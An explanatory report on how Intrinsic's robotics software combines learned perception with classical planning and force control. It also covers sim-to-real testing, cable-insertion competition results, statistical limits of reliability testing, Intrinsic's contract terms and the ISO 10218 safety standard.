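# How Intrinsic, Google's industrial robotics group, approaches safety and reliability when AI runs factory robots

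## What does Intrinsic supply, and how do learned and classical software share the work?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, usually with six or seven motorised joints, that carries a tool such as a gripper or a welding gun. It stands in a workcell, which consists of the robot, its tools, sensors, fixtures and guards, and the space in which it works. Traditionally, an engineer programs the arm point by point, and the arm repeats those points very precisely whether or not anything is there. If a part has shifted by a few centimetres, the gripper misses it, which is why Intrinsic calls most of today's automation "blind". This kind of programming suits a car plant that makes the same weld for years, but it suits a small machine shop badly because every new part needs a new program and often a new fixture to hold the part exactly where the program requires it.

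Intrinsic makes software intended to lift that restriction. The software locates parts and moves robot arms made by other companies to grasp and insert them. Intrinsic began at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. According to X, the team spent several years there combining machine learning with force control, motion planning and simulation. Intrinsic's chief executive, Wendy Tan White (2021), announced the new Alphabet company in *Introducing Intrinsic* on 23 July 2021. On 25 February 2026 Intrinsic joined Google as a distinct group that works closely with the research lab Google DeepMind.

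Reliability here means how often the robot completes its task correctly without stopping or needing help. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of injury to people. A robot can have either one without the other. For example, an arm that never misses a part is still unsafe if it swings through a walkway. Nearly everything Intrinsic publishes about its software concerns reliability.

### Skills and behaviour trees

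Engineers build an application in Flowstate, Intrinsic's web-based environment. According to Intrinsic's *Technical Specifications*, customers create a digital twin, a virtual model of their workcell, and then combine skills into a behaviour tree. A skill is a reusable software block for one robot behaviour, such as locating a part or moving the arm. Intrinsic provides some skills, and customers can write their own in Python or C++.

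A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of steps. Each step returns success or failure when it runs, and the branches above it use that result to decide whether to carry on, try again or fall back on something else, such as putting the part aside. Steps also pass data to each other, so the position one skill outputs becomes the input of the next. Factory cells have long relied on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that run a notation called ladder logic. Intrinsic's software runs the tree directly instead of translating it into ladder logic, as Intrinsic's *Frequently asked questions* explains. The software runs on an industrial PC at the factory, under IntrinsicOS, a version of Linux adapted to communicate with robot controllers. The PC can keep production going for a limited time if the internet connection is interrupted.

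### From camera to socket

For example, a robot that must pick a small electrical connector out of a tray and push it into a socket starts with a camera image. This step involves no learning, but the engineer must calibrate the camera for both its lens and its position in the workcell. If someone later knocks the camera, that will introduce an error into every estimate that follows.

The next step is pose estimation, which means working out the connector's position and orientation in three dimensions from the image. Intrinsic's *Create a pose estimator* describes five types of estimator. Two compare geometry using classical methods, and three use learned networks. One of the learned types uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks.

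| Pose estimator | Method | Cameras | Set-up time | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-based | Classical | Colour | Minutes, if the range of poses is narrow | Clutter, wide pose ranges, complicated shapes |
| Surface-based | Classical | Depth | Minutes | Flat or thin parts; transparent, black or very shiny parts |
| ML single-view | Learned | One colour camera | About 3 hours | Parts that blend into the background |
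| ML multi-view | Learned | Two or more colour cameras | 3 to 4 hours | Cameras unlike the one used in training |
| One Shot | Learned, from a foundation model | Two or more colour cameras | Minutes | Clutter; a base model that does not match the part |

All five estimator types handle only rigid parts, which excludes the cable behind the connector. They can also detect parts that are not there. A flat part seen from its thin side looks like little more than a rectangle, a shape common in factories, so Intrinsic advises engineers to exclude such views. The ML types need a computer-aided design (CAD) model with realistic surface materials, or their training does not carry over to the real part. Wrongly declaring a part symmetrical can also cause problems for insertion. Intrinsic gives the example of a connector that looks the same after half a turn but has two pins on one side and one on the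 other. If an engineer declares it symmetrical, the estimator may report it the wrong way round.

Intrinsic's *estimate_pose* skill returns a pose, a score and an identifier for each object it finds. An error can go unnoticed in two ways. The skill succeeds when it detects at least the minimum number of objects the engineer sets, and leaving the field blank sets the minimum to zero, so the skill can succeed on an empty tray. The skill also doesn't by itself update what Intrinsic calls the "belief world", the running model of the scene that later steps use to check for collisions. The engineer has to add another skill to move the virtual connector to its new position.

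Grasp planning takes the pose and returns a ranked list of ways to hold the part. The standard method in Intrinsic's *Plan a grasp* uses explicit rules. The engineer marks suitable places on the part, or lets the software mark the centre of each face, and the software generates candidate grasps there. It discards or penalises candidates that the arm cannot reach, that would collide with something in the belief world, or that approach at an awkward angle. An optional check tests whether the arm could reach the insertion point while holding the part that way. Without this check, the planner may choose a grasp that works for lifting the connector but not for inserting it.

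Customers can use a learned component here instead. In a demonstration that NVIDIA described, Intrinsic's software located sheet-metal parts, NVIDIA's Isaac Manipulator computed the grasps and a collision-free path, and Flowstate moved a KUKA arm along that path, taking about 8 seconds per pick.

Motion planning computes the path to the part and then to the socket. The main skill, documented in Intrinsic's *move_robot*, takes a target, joint limits and any constraints on the route, then computes and executes a timed trajectory. By default it tries the direct route first and searches for another only if that one fails. It treats two objects as colliding when their modelled shapes intersect, and the default safety margin is zero, according to Intrinsic's *Plan and execute motions*. Engineers can raise the margin, exempt chosen pairs of objects, or switch the check off for part of a motion,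 such as when the gripper backs away from something it has just touched. If the search runs out of time, the skill returns an error, even though a path may exist. Intrinsic recommends against using the setting that rounds off the corners of a path in terms of joint angles, because it can push the arm into objects that the original path avoided. Anyone who uses it should add at least 5 cm of margin, though this doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision.

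The last few millimetres are different because the connector has to touch the socket. Intrinsic's *move_to_contact* skill reads a force sensor at the wrist and advances the tool until the sensor measures a chosen force. It uses admittance control, a classical technique that converts measured force into motion, so the arm yields as if mounted on springs. At the recommended sideways stiffness of 200 to 500 newtons per metre, a push of 10 newtons moves the tool 2 to 5 cm. Intrinsic's *Apply force* lets an engineer combine simple actions (make contact, push, apply a force) into a small state machine with a condition on every transition. Intrinsic warns that the contact skill's motions are "not validated to be kinematically-feasible or collision-free". If the tool misses the socket, it can travel past the target until it touches something or the time runs out.

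Intrinsic's real-time control framework, which is also classical software, runs beneath all these skills. It executes motions and state machines in what Intrinsic's *C++ client API* calls hard real time, meaning that every calculation has a fixed deadline. It sends commands to the robot maker's own controller, which drives the motors. For KUKA arms, Intrinsic's *KUKA RSI setup* uses one network channel for motion and a slower one for status and for clearing faults. Failures at this level are ordinary ones, such as a wrong network address, mismatched software versions or a network card that needs a reboot, and mostly they keep the robot from starting. The robot maker's controller also contains the robot's safety system, which Intrinsic's software does not replace.

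### What the division buys

The engineering case for this arrangement is that a person or a program can check the learned software's output. A learned estimator may be opaque, but it outputs a pose, a few numbers that an engineer can display in the digital twin and compare with the real tray. Every later step can follow explicit rules, and the planner can test the entire path against explicit shapes before the arm moves. A single network that turned camera images directly into joint movements would produce no such intermediate result to check.

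Engineers can also trace a fault, such as the connector failing to seat, more easily because the skills separate different kinds of failure. The motion skill has separate error codes for collisions, unreachable targets and joint limits. The *grasp_object* skill distinguishes a grasp that the software could not plan from one that the gripper could not execute, and the contact skill distinguishes an approach that took too long from a contact that never settled.

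The tracing is weakest in pose estimation, though, where it would help most. The pose estimation skill has no error codes yet, and the behaviour tree treats a confident wrong pose as a success. The fault surfaces later, as a collision error in the planner or a timeout at the socket, and the code identifies the component that met the problem, which may not be the one that caused it. Intrinsic also does not draw a firm line between the dependable and the fallible parts. Its specifications group perception, pose estimation, motion planning and insertion together as "AI Capabilities", and describe the methods as "by definition probably inaccurate and erroneous from time to time".

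### A path is only as good as the scene model

A "collision-free" path avoids collisions in the modelled scene, but the robot can still hit something if the model is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gripper holds a part 200 mm long by one end, and the estimate of the part's pose is wrong by 1 degree and 2 mm. The angular error alone moves the far tip by 200 × sin 1°, or about 3.5 mm. If the position error points the same way, the tip is about 5.5 mm from its modelled place, and a path planned with 5 mm of clearance can end in a collision even though the planner checked it correctly. If the two errors are at right angles, the tip is only about 4 mm off and the same path works. The fault would therefore occur with some parts and not others, and engineers could easily blame the wrong component.

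A larger margin helps in open space but not at the socket, where the parts have to touch. There, the force-controlled skills take over and run without any collision check.

Unmodelled objects are a bigger problem than objects modelled slightly wrong. The planner does not account for a toolbox left on the table, or a person's arm, unless a sensor and a skill add it to the belief world. Collision checking therefore makes the task more reliable but does not, on its own, protect people.

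The obvious remedy for pose errors is better perception, and Intrinsic uses its most ambitious learned component for this. The Intrinsic Vision Model, introduced in October 2025, is a foundation model made up of specialised networks for detecting, locating, tracking and outlining objects. It takes images together with the part's CAD file, and Intrinsic says that it needs no training on the particular part and reaches sub-millimetre accuracy with ordinary colour cameras. These cameras cost roughly $500 to $1,000, which Intrinsic says is 5 to 20 times cheaper than specialised depth sensors. The model took first place in seven of eleven challenges in BOP, a public benchmark for pose estimation. Long parts also need an accurate angle. In the example above, a 1-degree error in angle would leave the tip 3.5 mm out even if the position were perfect.

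On 22 September 2026 Intrinsic released Intrinsic Core, a set of components under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence that work with ROS, the widely used open-source Robot Operating System. Smith (2026), in *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic*, lists real-time control, pose estimation, motion planning, grasp planning, simulation, camera calibration and hardware drivers, along with a reference design for a robot that loads and unloads machine tools. The release does not include the Vision Model. Core's pose estimation builds on NVIDIA's FoundationPose, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*. Outsiders can inspect Core's planning and control code, but the Vision Model's benchmark results do not show how accurately a robot running Core will locate a part.

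### Where learning is moving into planning and control

Research on several robots sharing one space most clearly challenges the division. In *RoboBallet*, which Google DeepMind and Intrinsic funded, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to plan for up to eight arms at once. A planner for such a cell must decide which arm does which task, in what order, and along what path, and each decision affects the others. Eight arms with seven joints each have 56 joint angles to coordinate, and the running time of the usual search methods grows exponentially with that number. Engineers therefore plan these cells by hand, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours.

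RoboBallet represents the cell as a graph in which each robot, task and obstacle is a node and the links encode their relative positions. The network learns one way to process each kind of link (robot to task, robot to obstacle, robot to robot) and applies it to every link of that kind, so the network stays the same size however crowded the cell becomes. The computation grows with the number of links, which is about R² + RT + RO for R robots, T tasks and O obstacles. A cell with 8 robots, 40 tasks and 30 obstacles has about 624 links.

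Every tenth of a second, the network outputs a target speed for every joint. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) in about a million randomly generated virtual cells. The reward at each step was the increase in the fraction of tasks completed, minus a penalty for each robot that would have collided. Early in training the arms rarely reached anything, so Lai and colleagues also took failed attempts and moved some of the tasks to places the arms had reached, which turned the failures into examples of success. The network solved 95% of tasks after 6 to 24 hours of training and kept improving for days.

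Once trained, RoboBallet took about 0.3 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor to compute one planning step for the largest cell, more than 300 times faster than the robots would move. On small problems, where near-optimal plans were available for comparison, its plans took about as long to execute as those of a conventional planner combined with an exhaustive search over task orders. RoboBallet had more leeway in that comparison because it only had to come within 2.5 cm and 15 degrees of each target, which the conventional planner had to hit exactly. But the conventional planner could ignore collisions between robots.

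Going from four arms to eight cut the average execution time from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds, a reduction of 40%. Lai and colleagues call this a 60% reduction, and Intrinsic's *The problem with manual robot programming* repeats that figure, but the new time is 60% of the old one. Intrinsic also writes that the plans often beat traditional methods and expert designs by about 25% in lab tests, but Lai and colleagues' paper contains no such result. SiliconANGLE (2024) had reported the same percentage a year earlier, for four simulated robots on a virtual welding job.

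RoboBallet replaces the search for a path but still relies on conventional software to test for collisions at every step and halt any arm that is about to hit something. The whole plan can also be run in simulation and inspected before a real arm moves. Unlike common search methods, RoboBallet has no theoretical guarantee of eventually finding a path if one exists. Its headline results with eight arms come from simulation. In the physical tests, four arms executed plans, after smoothing and with a 1 cm collision margin. The tasks consisted of reaching a point, with no grasping or insertion, and the 2.5 cm tolerance is far too coarse for inserting a connector. Intrinsic presents the most adaptive use, replanning during production when a part shifts or a robot fails, as a future possibility.

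Learned insertion is at an earlier stage as a product, although Intrinsic's team was already using machine learning with force control to plug in connectors when it was part of X. Engineers still set the stiffnesses, forces and conditions that Flowstate's contact and force skills depend on. In October 2025, Intrinsic invited outside developers to compete for a $180,000 prize pool by training models to insert cables, a type of problem it called "unsolved".

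Google's Gemini models are even further from deployment. When Intrinsic joined Google, it said it would use them but did not say for which step. Its newest hardware, a modular AI robot cell, was also still a prototype when the group showed it at a Chicago trade fair in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intrinsic unveils next-gen accessible modular automated industrial AI robotic assembly* (2026). If Gemini drafts behaviour trees for an engineer to review, every check described above stays in place. With a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements, there would be no separate pose and grasp to inspect. Software could still test the proposed movement for collisions, as RoboBallet does, but it would need an accurate model of the scene from another source.

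## What do tests in simulation and on real robots show?

Flowstate tests applications in a model of the factory, and an application that passes may perform differently on physical hardware. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Anyone judging Intrinsic's software has to estimate that gap, because some of the most impressive results, including RoboBallet's with eight arms, come from simulation.

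### From digital twin to hardware

The engineer first builds the digital twin by placing models of the robot, gripper, table, fixtures and parts where they should stand in the workcell. The models usually come from CAD files, which show the cell as designed, and the built cell always differs a little. For example, if the robot's base leans by 0.1 degree, a gripper 1 metre away is about 1.7 mm from its modelled position.

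Calibration measures such differences so that the engineer can correct the twin. To calibrate a camera, engineers usually photograph a printed pattern from many positions, and software computes the camera placement that best fits all the images. Intrinsic Core automates this step, according to Smith, and its simulation services update as an engineer builds a process, so the engineer can test it before it is finished.

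The engineer then runs the behaviour tree in simulation, fixes what fails, and deploys the application to the industrial PC. This works smoothly only if the real arm accepts the same commands as the simulated one. Yadu's *AI for Industry Challenge*, a forum post by an Intrinsic software engineer about a 2026 competition, lists among the tools for entrants a "hardware abstraction layer", software that gives a program the same interface to simulated and real robots. Once someone has assessed the risks of the physical cell, engineers typically start it at low speed and watch for places where the robot behaves differently from its digital twin. They then correct the model, the calibration or the process, and run it again.

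Simulation is good at showing whether the arm can reach every position, whether it hits a fixture on the way, and whether the steps run in a workable order. It also estimates cycle time (how long the cell takes per part) fairly well, because the robot's speed limits are known. The estimate is less accurate when the time depends on contact, since a connector that catches on the rim of its socket may need several attempts.

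Contact is difficult to simulate because small details have large effects. Whether a plug slides in or jams depends on friction, tiny chamfers at the socket's edge and how much the gripper's fingers flex. CAD files rarely record any of these accurately. Flexible cables are even harder to simulate. Simulators commonly treat a cable as a chain of short pieces joined by springs, but a real cable also keeps some of the curl from its reel and pulls on the connector in a direction that varies from cable to cable.

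Real camera images also differ from simulated ones, for example when afternoon sun comes through a window or a shiny part has oil on it. Worn grippers and parts from a new supplier change the cell after the engineer has finished modelling it. A simulator also can't reliably predict when a worker will lean in to free a stuck part, which matters more for safety than for reliability.

Simulators are getting better at modeling delicate work. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for NVIDIA, a chipmaker that sells simulation tools, reports that researchers now use simulators to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. But training in an imperfect simulator is easier to justify than testing in one. Engineers can vary the friction and lighting during training so that the real values probably fall within the range, and a physical test will reveal what they missed. If they rely on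 the simulator for testing too, they won't find those problems until production.

### The AI for Industry Challenge

Intrinsic's cable competition was an unusually good way to measure the gap between simulation and reality, because it used the same task in simulation and on a physical robot. Entrants had to write software for wiring server trays, a job people do by hand today. The robot was a Universal Robots UR5e arm with a two-finger gripper, a force sensor and three cameras on its wrist.

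Yadu set out three phases for the competition. Qualification ran from March to mid-May 2026. Teams trained their models in any simulator they liked, and the organisers scored the submissions in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. Teams that advanced then had until mid-July to build a complete application in Flowstate with the Intrinsic Vision Model. Only the last phase, due to end on 25 August, used real robots. The winning team was to receive $100,000 of the $180,000 prize pool.

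Intrinsic (2026) reported in June that the competition drew more than 5,000 registrations and 1,600 teams from over 115 countries. Only 14% of the participants worked in robotics. Eight teams, 0.5% of the total, achieved near-perfect scores in simulation. The rules allowed 30 teams to advance, but the organisers let 31 through because of a discrepancy in closing times, which they acknowledged in *AIC Qualification Phase Results & Advancing Teams*.

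Eight near-perfect scores show that the simulated task was solvable, including by people outside robotics. They are weaker evidence of any one team's reliability, because the highest scores among 1,600 teams will tend to include some good luck, and three months of work with a known simulator favors software that suits how that simulator models friction and light.

Most teams had a harder time. One entrant posted *My first Results* for a vision-language-action model that had not yet plugged in any connectors in Gazebo.

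### The cost of imperfect perception

A solo entrant's account in the Robotics Handbook's *Intrinsic AI Challenge* suggests that the difficulty was in locating the port precisely. In a practice mode that supplied the port's exact position and orientation, the entrant's hand-written program scored more than 280 points out of 300, with a best score of 286. The program approached the port, aligned the plug and inserted it while monitoring the force.

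The entrant then had to find the port from camera images. Simple image processing failed when the lighting or the board's position changed. Neural networks trained to locate or outline the port did better but needed a lot of labelled data. An object detector found the port, but not precisely enough for insertion. Finally, the entrant trained a model on recordings of a person steering the arm. The model "fell apart" in the evaluation, where the board moved around and several network cards appeared at once. The entrant thought the recordings covered too few such scenes.

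This evaluation was almost certainly run in simulation, although the Robotics Handbook calls it "real-world". The entrant's full write-up dates from May 2026, when the organisers were scoring submissions in the Gazebo simulator and had reserved the physical robot for finalists later in the summer. So the model failed before it was tested on a real cable, where differences between simulation and reality would have added to the difficulty.

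*WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, measures the same problem. It tested policies trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, some using the exact state of the scene and others using camera images. Policies with the exact state inserted a cylindrical connector, a box-shaped one and a DisplayPort plug in 93 to 95% of attempts. Those using images succeeded in 41% of attempts with the cylinder, 6% with the box and 3% with the DisplayPort plug. Most of the image-based DisplayPort attempts never reached the socket.

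These figures don't predict how often a Flowstate application would succeed, because Intrinsic usually uses a separate pose estimator and force-controlled insertion, whereas the *WireCraft* policies had to learn to interpret images and move the arm together. But the comparison does show that a high score can depend almost entirely on information that a factory robot isn't automatically given. A simulated success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the software had to find the part itself.

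### What happened on the physical robots

Ten finalists ran their software on a workcell at Intrinsic's headquarters in California. Intrinsic writes that they deployed it "from thousands of miles away", using its platform to go from simulation to reality. This is good evidence that an engineer can easily transfer a program to a distant robot without rewriting it, which saves time and travel. It doesn't show whether the robot then seats the connector, and Intrinsic's challenge page gives no success rates for the finalists.

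Intrinsic celebrated the winners on 22 September 2026 at ROSCon Global, a conference for ROS developers, under the headline "Robotics is hard". The most useful figures would be each finalist's score in Gazebo next to its success rate on the real cell, with the number of attempts. They would show whether the teams with near-perfect scores in Gazebo also did best on the hardware, and so how good a guide Gazebo is for this task.

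An earlier competition, the 2025 Perception Challenge for Bin-Picking, did publish scores from physical tests. Intrinsic sponsored the challenge, which asked teams to estimate the poses of parts so that a robot could pick them up. Intrinsic said it judges vision software by whether a real robot completes the pick, because the usual accuracy measures are disconnected from how factories use the results. For example, a pose estimate that is off by 2 mm may be accurate enough for one gripper but useless for another.

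More than 450 teams entered, and five pieces of software reached the final on a real arm. They scored 14, 13, 13, 10 and 0, according to OpenCV (2025), the computer-vision organisation that ran the contest. The last result is the most useful because it shows that software can qualify for the final and still score nothing on the robot. OpenCV doesn't give the reason, which could be anything from poor pose estimates to a fault in connecting the software to the cell.

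OpenCV also doesn't state the number of attempts in its results, so the scores can't be turned into success rates. A score of 14 would mean 93% success over 15 attempts but 47% over 30. The scores allow a rough comparison between finalists. One team's version trained on the parts scored 13, and its "one-shot" version, which worked from very limited training data, scored 10. The trained version would be expected to score higher, but a three-point difference in a single final could easily be chance. Intrinsic lists lighting, translucent materials and awkward part shapes as persistent problems.

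The clearest physical measurements for cable insertion come from outside Intrinsic. *GaP* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents assemble a robot program as a graph of modules. In one test, the program inserted USB-C cables into a row of seven real ports. The robot aligned the plug, touched the port, and then tried positions within a 1 cm square around the point of contact. It looked for a position where the plug moved in more than 3 mm with less than 10 newtons of force. It counted an insertion as successful once the plug was over 6 mm deep at 30 newtons. Each insertion took about 30 seconds.

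The robot succeeded in 121 of 130 trials, or 93%. By a standard calculation, that is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4% to 13%. When the robot filled seven ports in sequence, it made 32 of 35 insertions (91%) over five runs in ascending order, and the same number over five runs in descending order. In ascending order, the three failures fell in three different runs, so only two runs filled every port. In descending order, all three fell in one run, so the other four were complete. A factory that needs all seven cables in place would care far more about the number of complete runs than about the insertion rate.

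These physical systems rely heavily on force sensing. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a robot inserted a cable harness using FoundationPose, the NVIDIA pose estimator that Intrinsic Core also builds on. When the camera-guided attempt failed, the robot pressed lightly and searched in a spiral until the connector dropped in. The set-up also needed the connector to start within 5 cm of its socket and the cable to hang within 45 degrees of vertical, which someone would have to ensure on a real line.

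*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory deployment that combined learned cable insertion with soldering. When a load cell detected that the cable was stuck, the robot pulled it back and tried again. An earlier version, which only imitated recorded demonstrations, had a low success rate and was distracted by cables it had already soldered. A simulator could in principle reproduce this problem, but only if an engineer had thought to include the finished cables.

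### How many clean runs are enough?

Even a small failure rate means many errors in a factory. A robot cell that makes 10,000 movements a day and succeeds at 99% of them will fail 100 times a day. Cutting that to one failure a day requires a 99.99% success rate.

Testing for such rates takes many trials. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

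So 300 runs in a row without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, which still allows almost 100 errors a day on the line above. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates ruled out | Errors a day still possible at 10,000 movements | Testing time at 30 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | About 1,000 | 15 minutes |
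| 300 | Above about 1% | About 100 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | About 10 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | About 1 | 250 hours |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble production. Three hundred insertions of the same cable, in one afternoon and under one lamp, provide less evidence about production than 300 insertions under the varied conditions found there. The clustered failures in *GaP* also suggest that insertions in the same run may not be independent, since the next one may be more likely to fail once something has gone wrong.

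Simulation can shorten testing because a data centre can run thousands of virtual cells at once, but the 3/n limit then applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose that one real connector in 50 has a slightly bent pin, that the robot always fails on those, and that the simulator contains only perfect connectors. A million clean simulated runs would put the limit at 0.0003%, while the real failure rate would still be 2%. More runs of the same simulation wouldn't reduce that error. Engineers can find it through physical trials, or by collecting real failures and adding them to the simulation.

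### Exceptions, people and Foxconn

In a May 2026 interview with Robotics & Automation News, Stefan Nusser, Intrinsic's chief product and commercial officer, said of AI's reliability that "it is not 100% yet". Nusser said that the latest models are extremely precise and steadily improving, but that the last few percentage points matter enormously in manufacturing because rare cases cause the downtime and quality problems. Nusser proposed designing the whole production system to handle exceptions safely and productively, often with human oversight.

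This approach is sensible, and the physical experiments support it. If each attempt failed independently 7% of the time, roughly the rate in *GaP*, one automatic retry would reduce the failure rate to about 0.5%. Real retries will usually help less because some problems, such as a bent pin, will also make the second attempt fail. Retrying also requires the software to detect the failure. If a skill reports success when the tray is empty, no exception is triggered and nobody comes to check.

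The best evidence of how well this works would come from Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer with which Intrinsic launched a joint venture in November 2025. A production line making 10,000 movements a day would supply 30,000 trials in three days, on real parts and with the variation that a laboratory leaves out. Intrinsic said in June 2026 that Foxconn would pilot a custom version of its AI workcell in its factories "later this year". By early December, Intrinsic's blog had listed two more posts, one about Intrinsic Core and one about the challenge winners, and neither headline mentions the pilot.

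Neither the June announcement nor Nusser's interview contains production figures from Foxconn. Nusser said the partnership had taught Intrinsic that even high-volume factories vary more than people imagine, between parts, product generations and line conditions. If he is right, that is a reason to want the figures, because simulators and short demonstrations tend to miss such variation. Useful figures would include the success rate per insertion, how many times a day a person had to step in, and how long each stoppage lasted.

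Reliability also affects safety, because some errors require a worker to go near the robot. Suppose automatic retries clear 90 of the errors in the cell with 100 errors a day. A worker still has to deal with the other ten, which takes half an hour a day at three minutes each. If the worker can clear them from a screen, the main effect is lost production, but if each one requires reaching into the workcell to free a jammed connector, the worker is next to the robot ten times a day.

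## Who must keep people safe, and what do ISO 10218 and the law require?

Intrinsic's contract terms make the customer responsible for the safety of a worker who reaches into the cell to free a jammed connector. Intrinsic states in its Technical Specifications that its services do not "override or substitute" the safety system in the robot maker's controller.

### What Intrinsic leaves to its customers

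Engineers can cap the arm's speed, acceleration and joint angles in Flowstate, but these caps affect only the motions that the software generates. If an engineer caps one motion at 250 mm per second, another skill can still command a faster one, and then only the controller's own speed monitoring will stop the arm. Customers therefore have to configure the controller's limits separately, following the robot maker's specifications.

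Customers must also supervise and verify the AI components, which will sometimes be wrong. Qualified people should assess the risks of every cell, and the customer must set up adequate safety systems before running an application on real hardware. Intrinsic's templates and sample code do not include safety measures, and its documentation does not give comprehensive safety guidance. An Intrinsic employee's comments on a customer's cell count as "mere opinions" for the customer to check.

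Customers' safety duties continue once the robot is working. Under Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service*, they must keep written safety procedures, test the application on their own equipment, respond to erratic behaviour, train staff and warn anyone nearby. They must also revise the procedures when the equipment, application or surroundings change.

The same terms bar use in nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation, air traffic control and weapons, and in any other setting with "heightened risks of death, personal injury", environmental damage or financial loss. The restriction on other settings is hard to apply because the terms don't define a normal level of risk. An arm that swings 50 kg castings is more dangerous than one that plugs in connectors, but both are ordinary factory work.

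Under its *Platform Terms of Service*, Intrinsic does not promise that it has designed or tested its services for any specific use. Its one express warranty is that the services will materially match the Technical Specifications. Since that document warns of AI errors, a single wrong pose would not obviously breach the warranty. If a third party brings a claim for an injury arising from use of the services, the customer must cover Intrinsic's costs. Intrinsic's liability for direct damages is capped at the fees for the previous twelve months, so a customer who paid $60,000 in that time could recover at most $60,000 for a wrecked production line. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, fraud or misconduct, or where the law forbids it.

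These clauses mainly settle who pays as between Intrinsic and its customer. They cannot remove an employer's legal duties to its workers.

### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Part 1 covers the robot itself, including emergency stops, speed monitoring and limits on the arm's range. ISO (2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" because an arm without a tool or a task can't yet do anything useful. Part 2 covers the finished application and its cell, including the layout, guards, grippers, commissioning and maintenance. The integrator, the company that assembles the robot, tools, software and guards into a working cell, carries out most of what Part 2 requires. A factory that assembles its own cell acts as the integrator.

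ISO revised both parts in February 2025. In the new edition of Part 2, ISO (2025) emphasises the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and its tools. A Flowstate behaviour tree and the connectors the robot handles would both count as part of the application. ISO explains that the sources of hazards are often unique to each application. For example, an arm carrying a small hot bolt can be more dangerous than the same arm carrying a large box of paper tissues.

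The revision also brought in the requirements for applications in which people and robots share a space, which had been in a separate document. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, a low-force arm is still dangerous if it holds a knife. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, clearer rules for safety functions, and two classes of robot, with a force test for Class I. Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that some of the added text only makes older expectations explicit, such as a safety factor for lifting.

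Neither part of ISO 10218 has a heading on AI or machine learning, and ISO's lists of the main changes do not mention either, but learned software is not exempt. ISO gives vision systems as an example of equipment that belongs to the robot system, so the risk assessment has to consider what happens when a pose estimator is wrong. If a learned component performed a safety function, it would also have to meet that function's performance requirements. Proving this would be difficult because engineers developed the usual methods for relays, sensors and conventional software.

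### Risk assessment and rated safety functions

A risk assessment starts with a list of everything people do in and around the cell, including cleaning, repairs and clearing jams. For each task, the assessor records what could hurt someone, how badly, how often they are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The integrator then tries to remove the hazard through design, for example by moving a tray so nobody has to reach past the arm. Guards and safety functions reduce the risk that remains, and warnings and training come last.

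A safety function, such as a protective stop, is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, rates these functions from performance level a, the least dependable, to e. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how much people are exposed to the hazard, and how likely they are to escape it. The worker in the earlier example enters the cell ten times a day for three minutes. If the arm could cause a serious injury and the worker could not dodge it, the standard's usual method gives level d. More frequent exposure would raise the required level to e.

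On Doosan Robotics' robots, a protective stop halts the arm when a light curtain, laser scanner or pressure mat detects someone. *Safety-rated Stop Function* rates this stop at performance level d in category 3, so no single fault should disable it. The probability of a dangerous failure is 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 1.6 failures a year across 1,000 robots running day and night. A failure is "dangerous" if the stop would not work when someone needed it, so an injury also requires a person to enter the robot's area before anyone notices the fault.

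The emergency stop on the same robots has an even lower figure, 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But it works only if someone presses the button, and Doosan Robotics treats it as a backup rather than a safeguard.

These figures can't be meaningfully compared with a robot's success rate, because a dangerous failure is a fault in the protective stop's hardware, which may do no harm for months, while a failed task is a wrong result on one attempt. The robot in *GaP*, for example, failed in about 7% of its cable insertions, which at 30 seconds each would be about eight failures an hour. That is more than 40 million times the rate for the protective stop, but the ratio doesn't show how much more dependable the stop is.

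Engineers also obtain the two numbers differently, counting insertion failures in trials but calculating the stop's figure from its components' failure rates, its redundancy and the share of faults its self-tests catch. By the 3/n rule, confirming the stop's figure through testing alone would take about 17 million hours without a failure, or 1,900 years on one robot.

The calculation does not work for a neural network, which can give a wrong answer even when every chip works correctly. Conventional software can also fail this way, so engineers check its code against a detailed specification. Nobody can write such a specification for every image a camera might produce.

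Doosan's figure also covers only the robot's part of the chain. Engineers add the failure rates of the light curtain and any separate safety controller to it. None of these numbers accounts for whether the integrator put the curtain in the right place.

### The law in Europe and the United States

As of early December 2026, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) still governs new robot cells in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Under both laws, whoever completes the cell generally counts as its manufacturer and must show that the cell meets the essential health and safety requirements.

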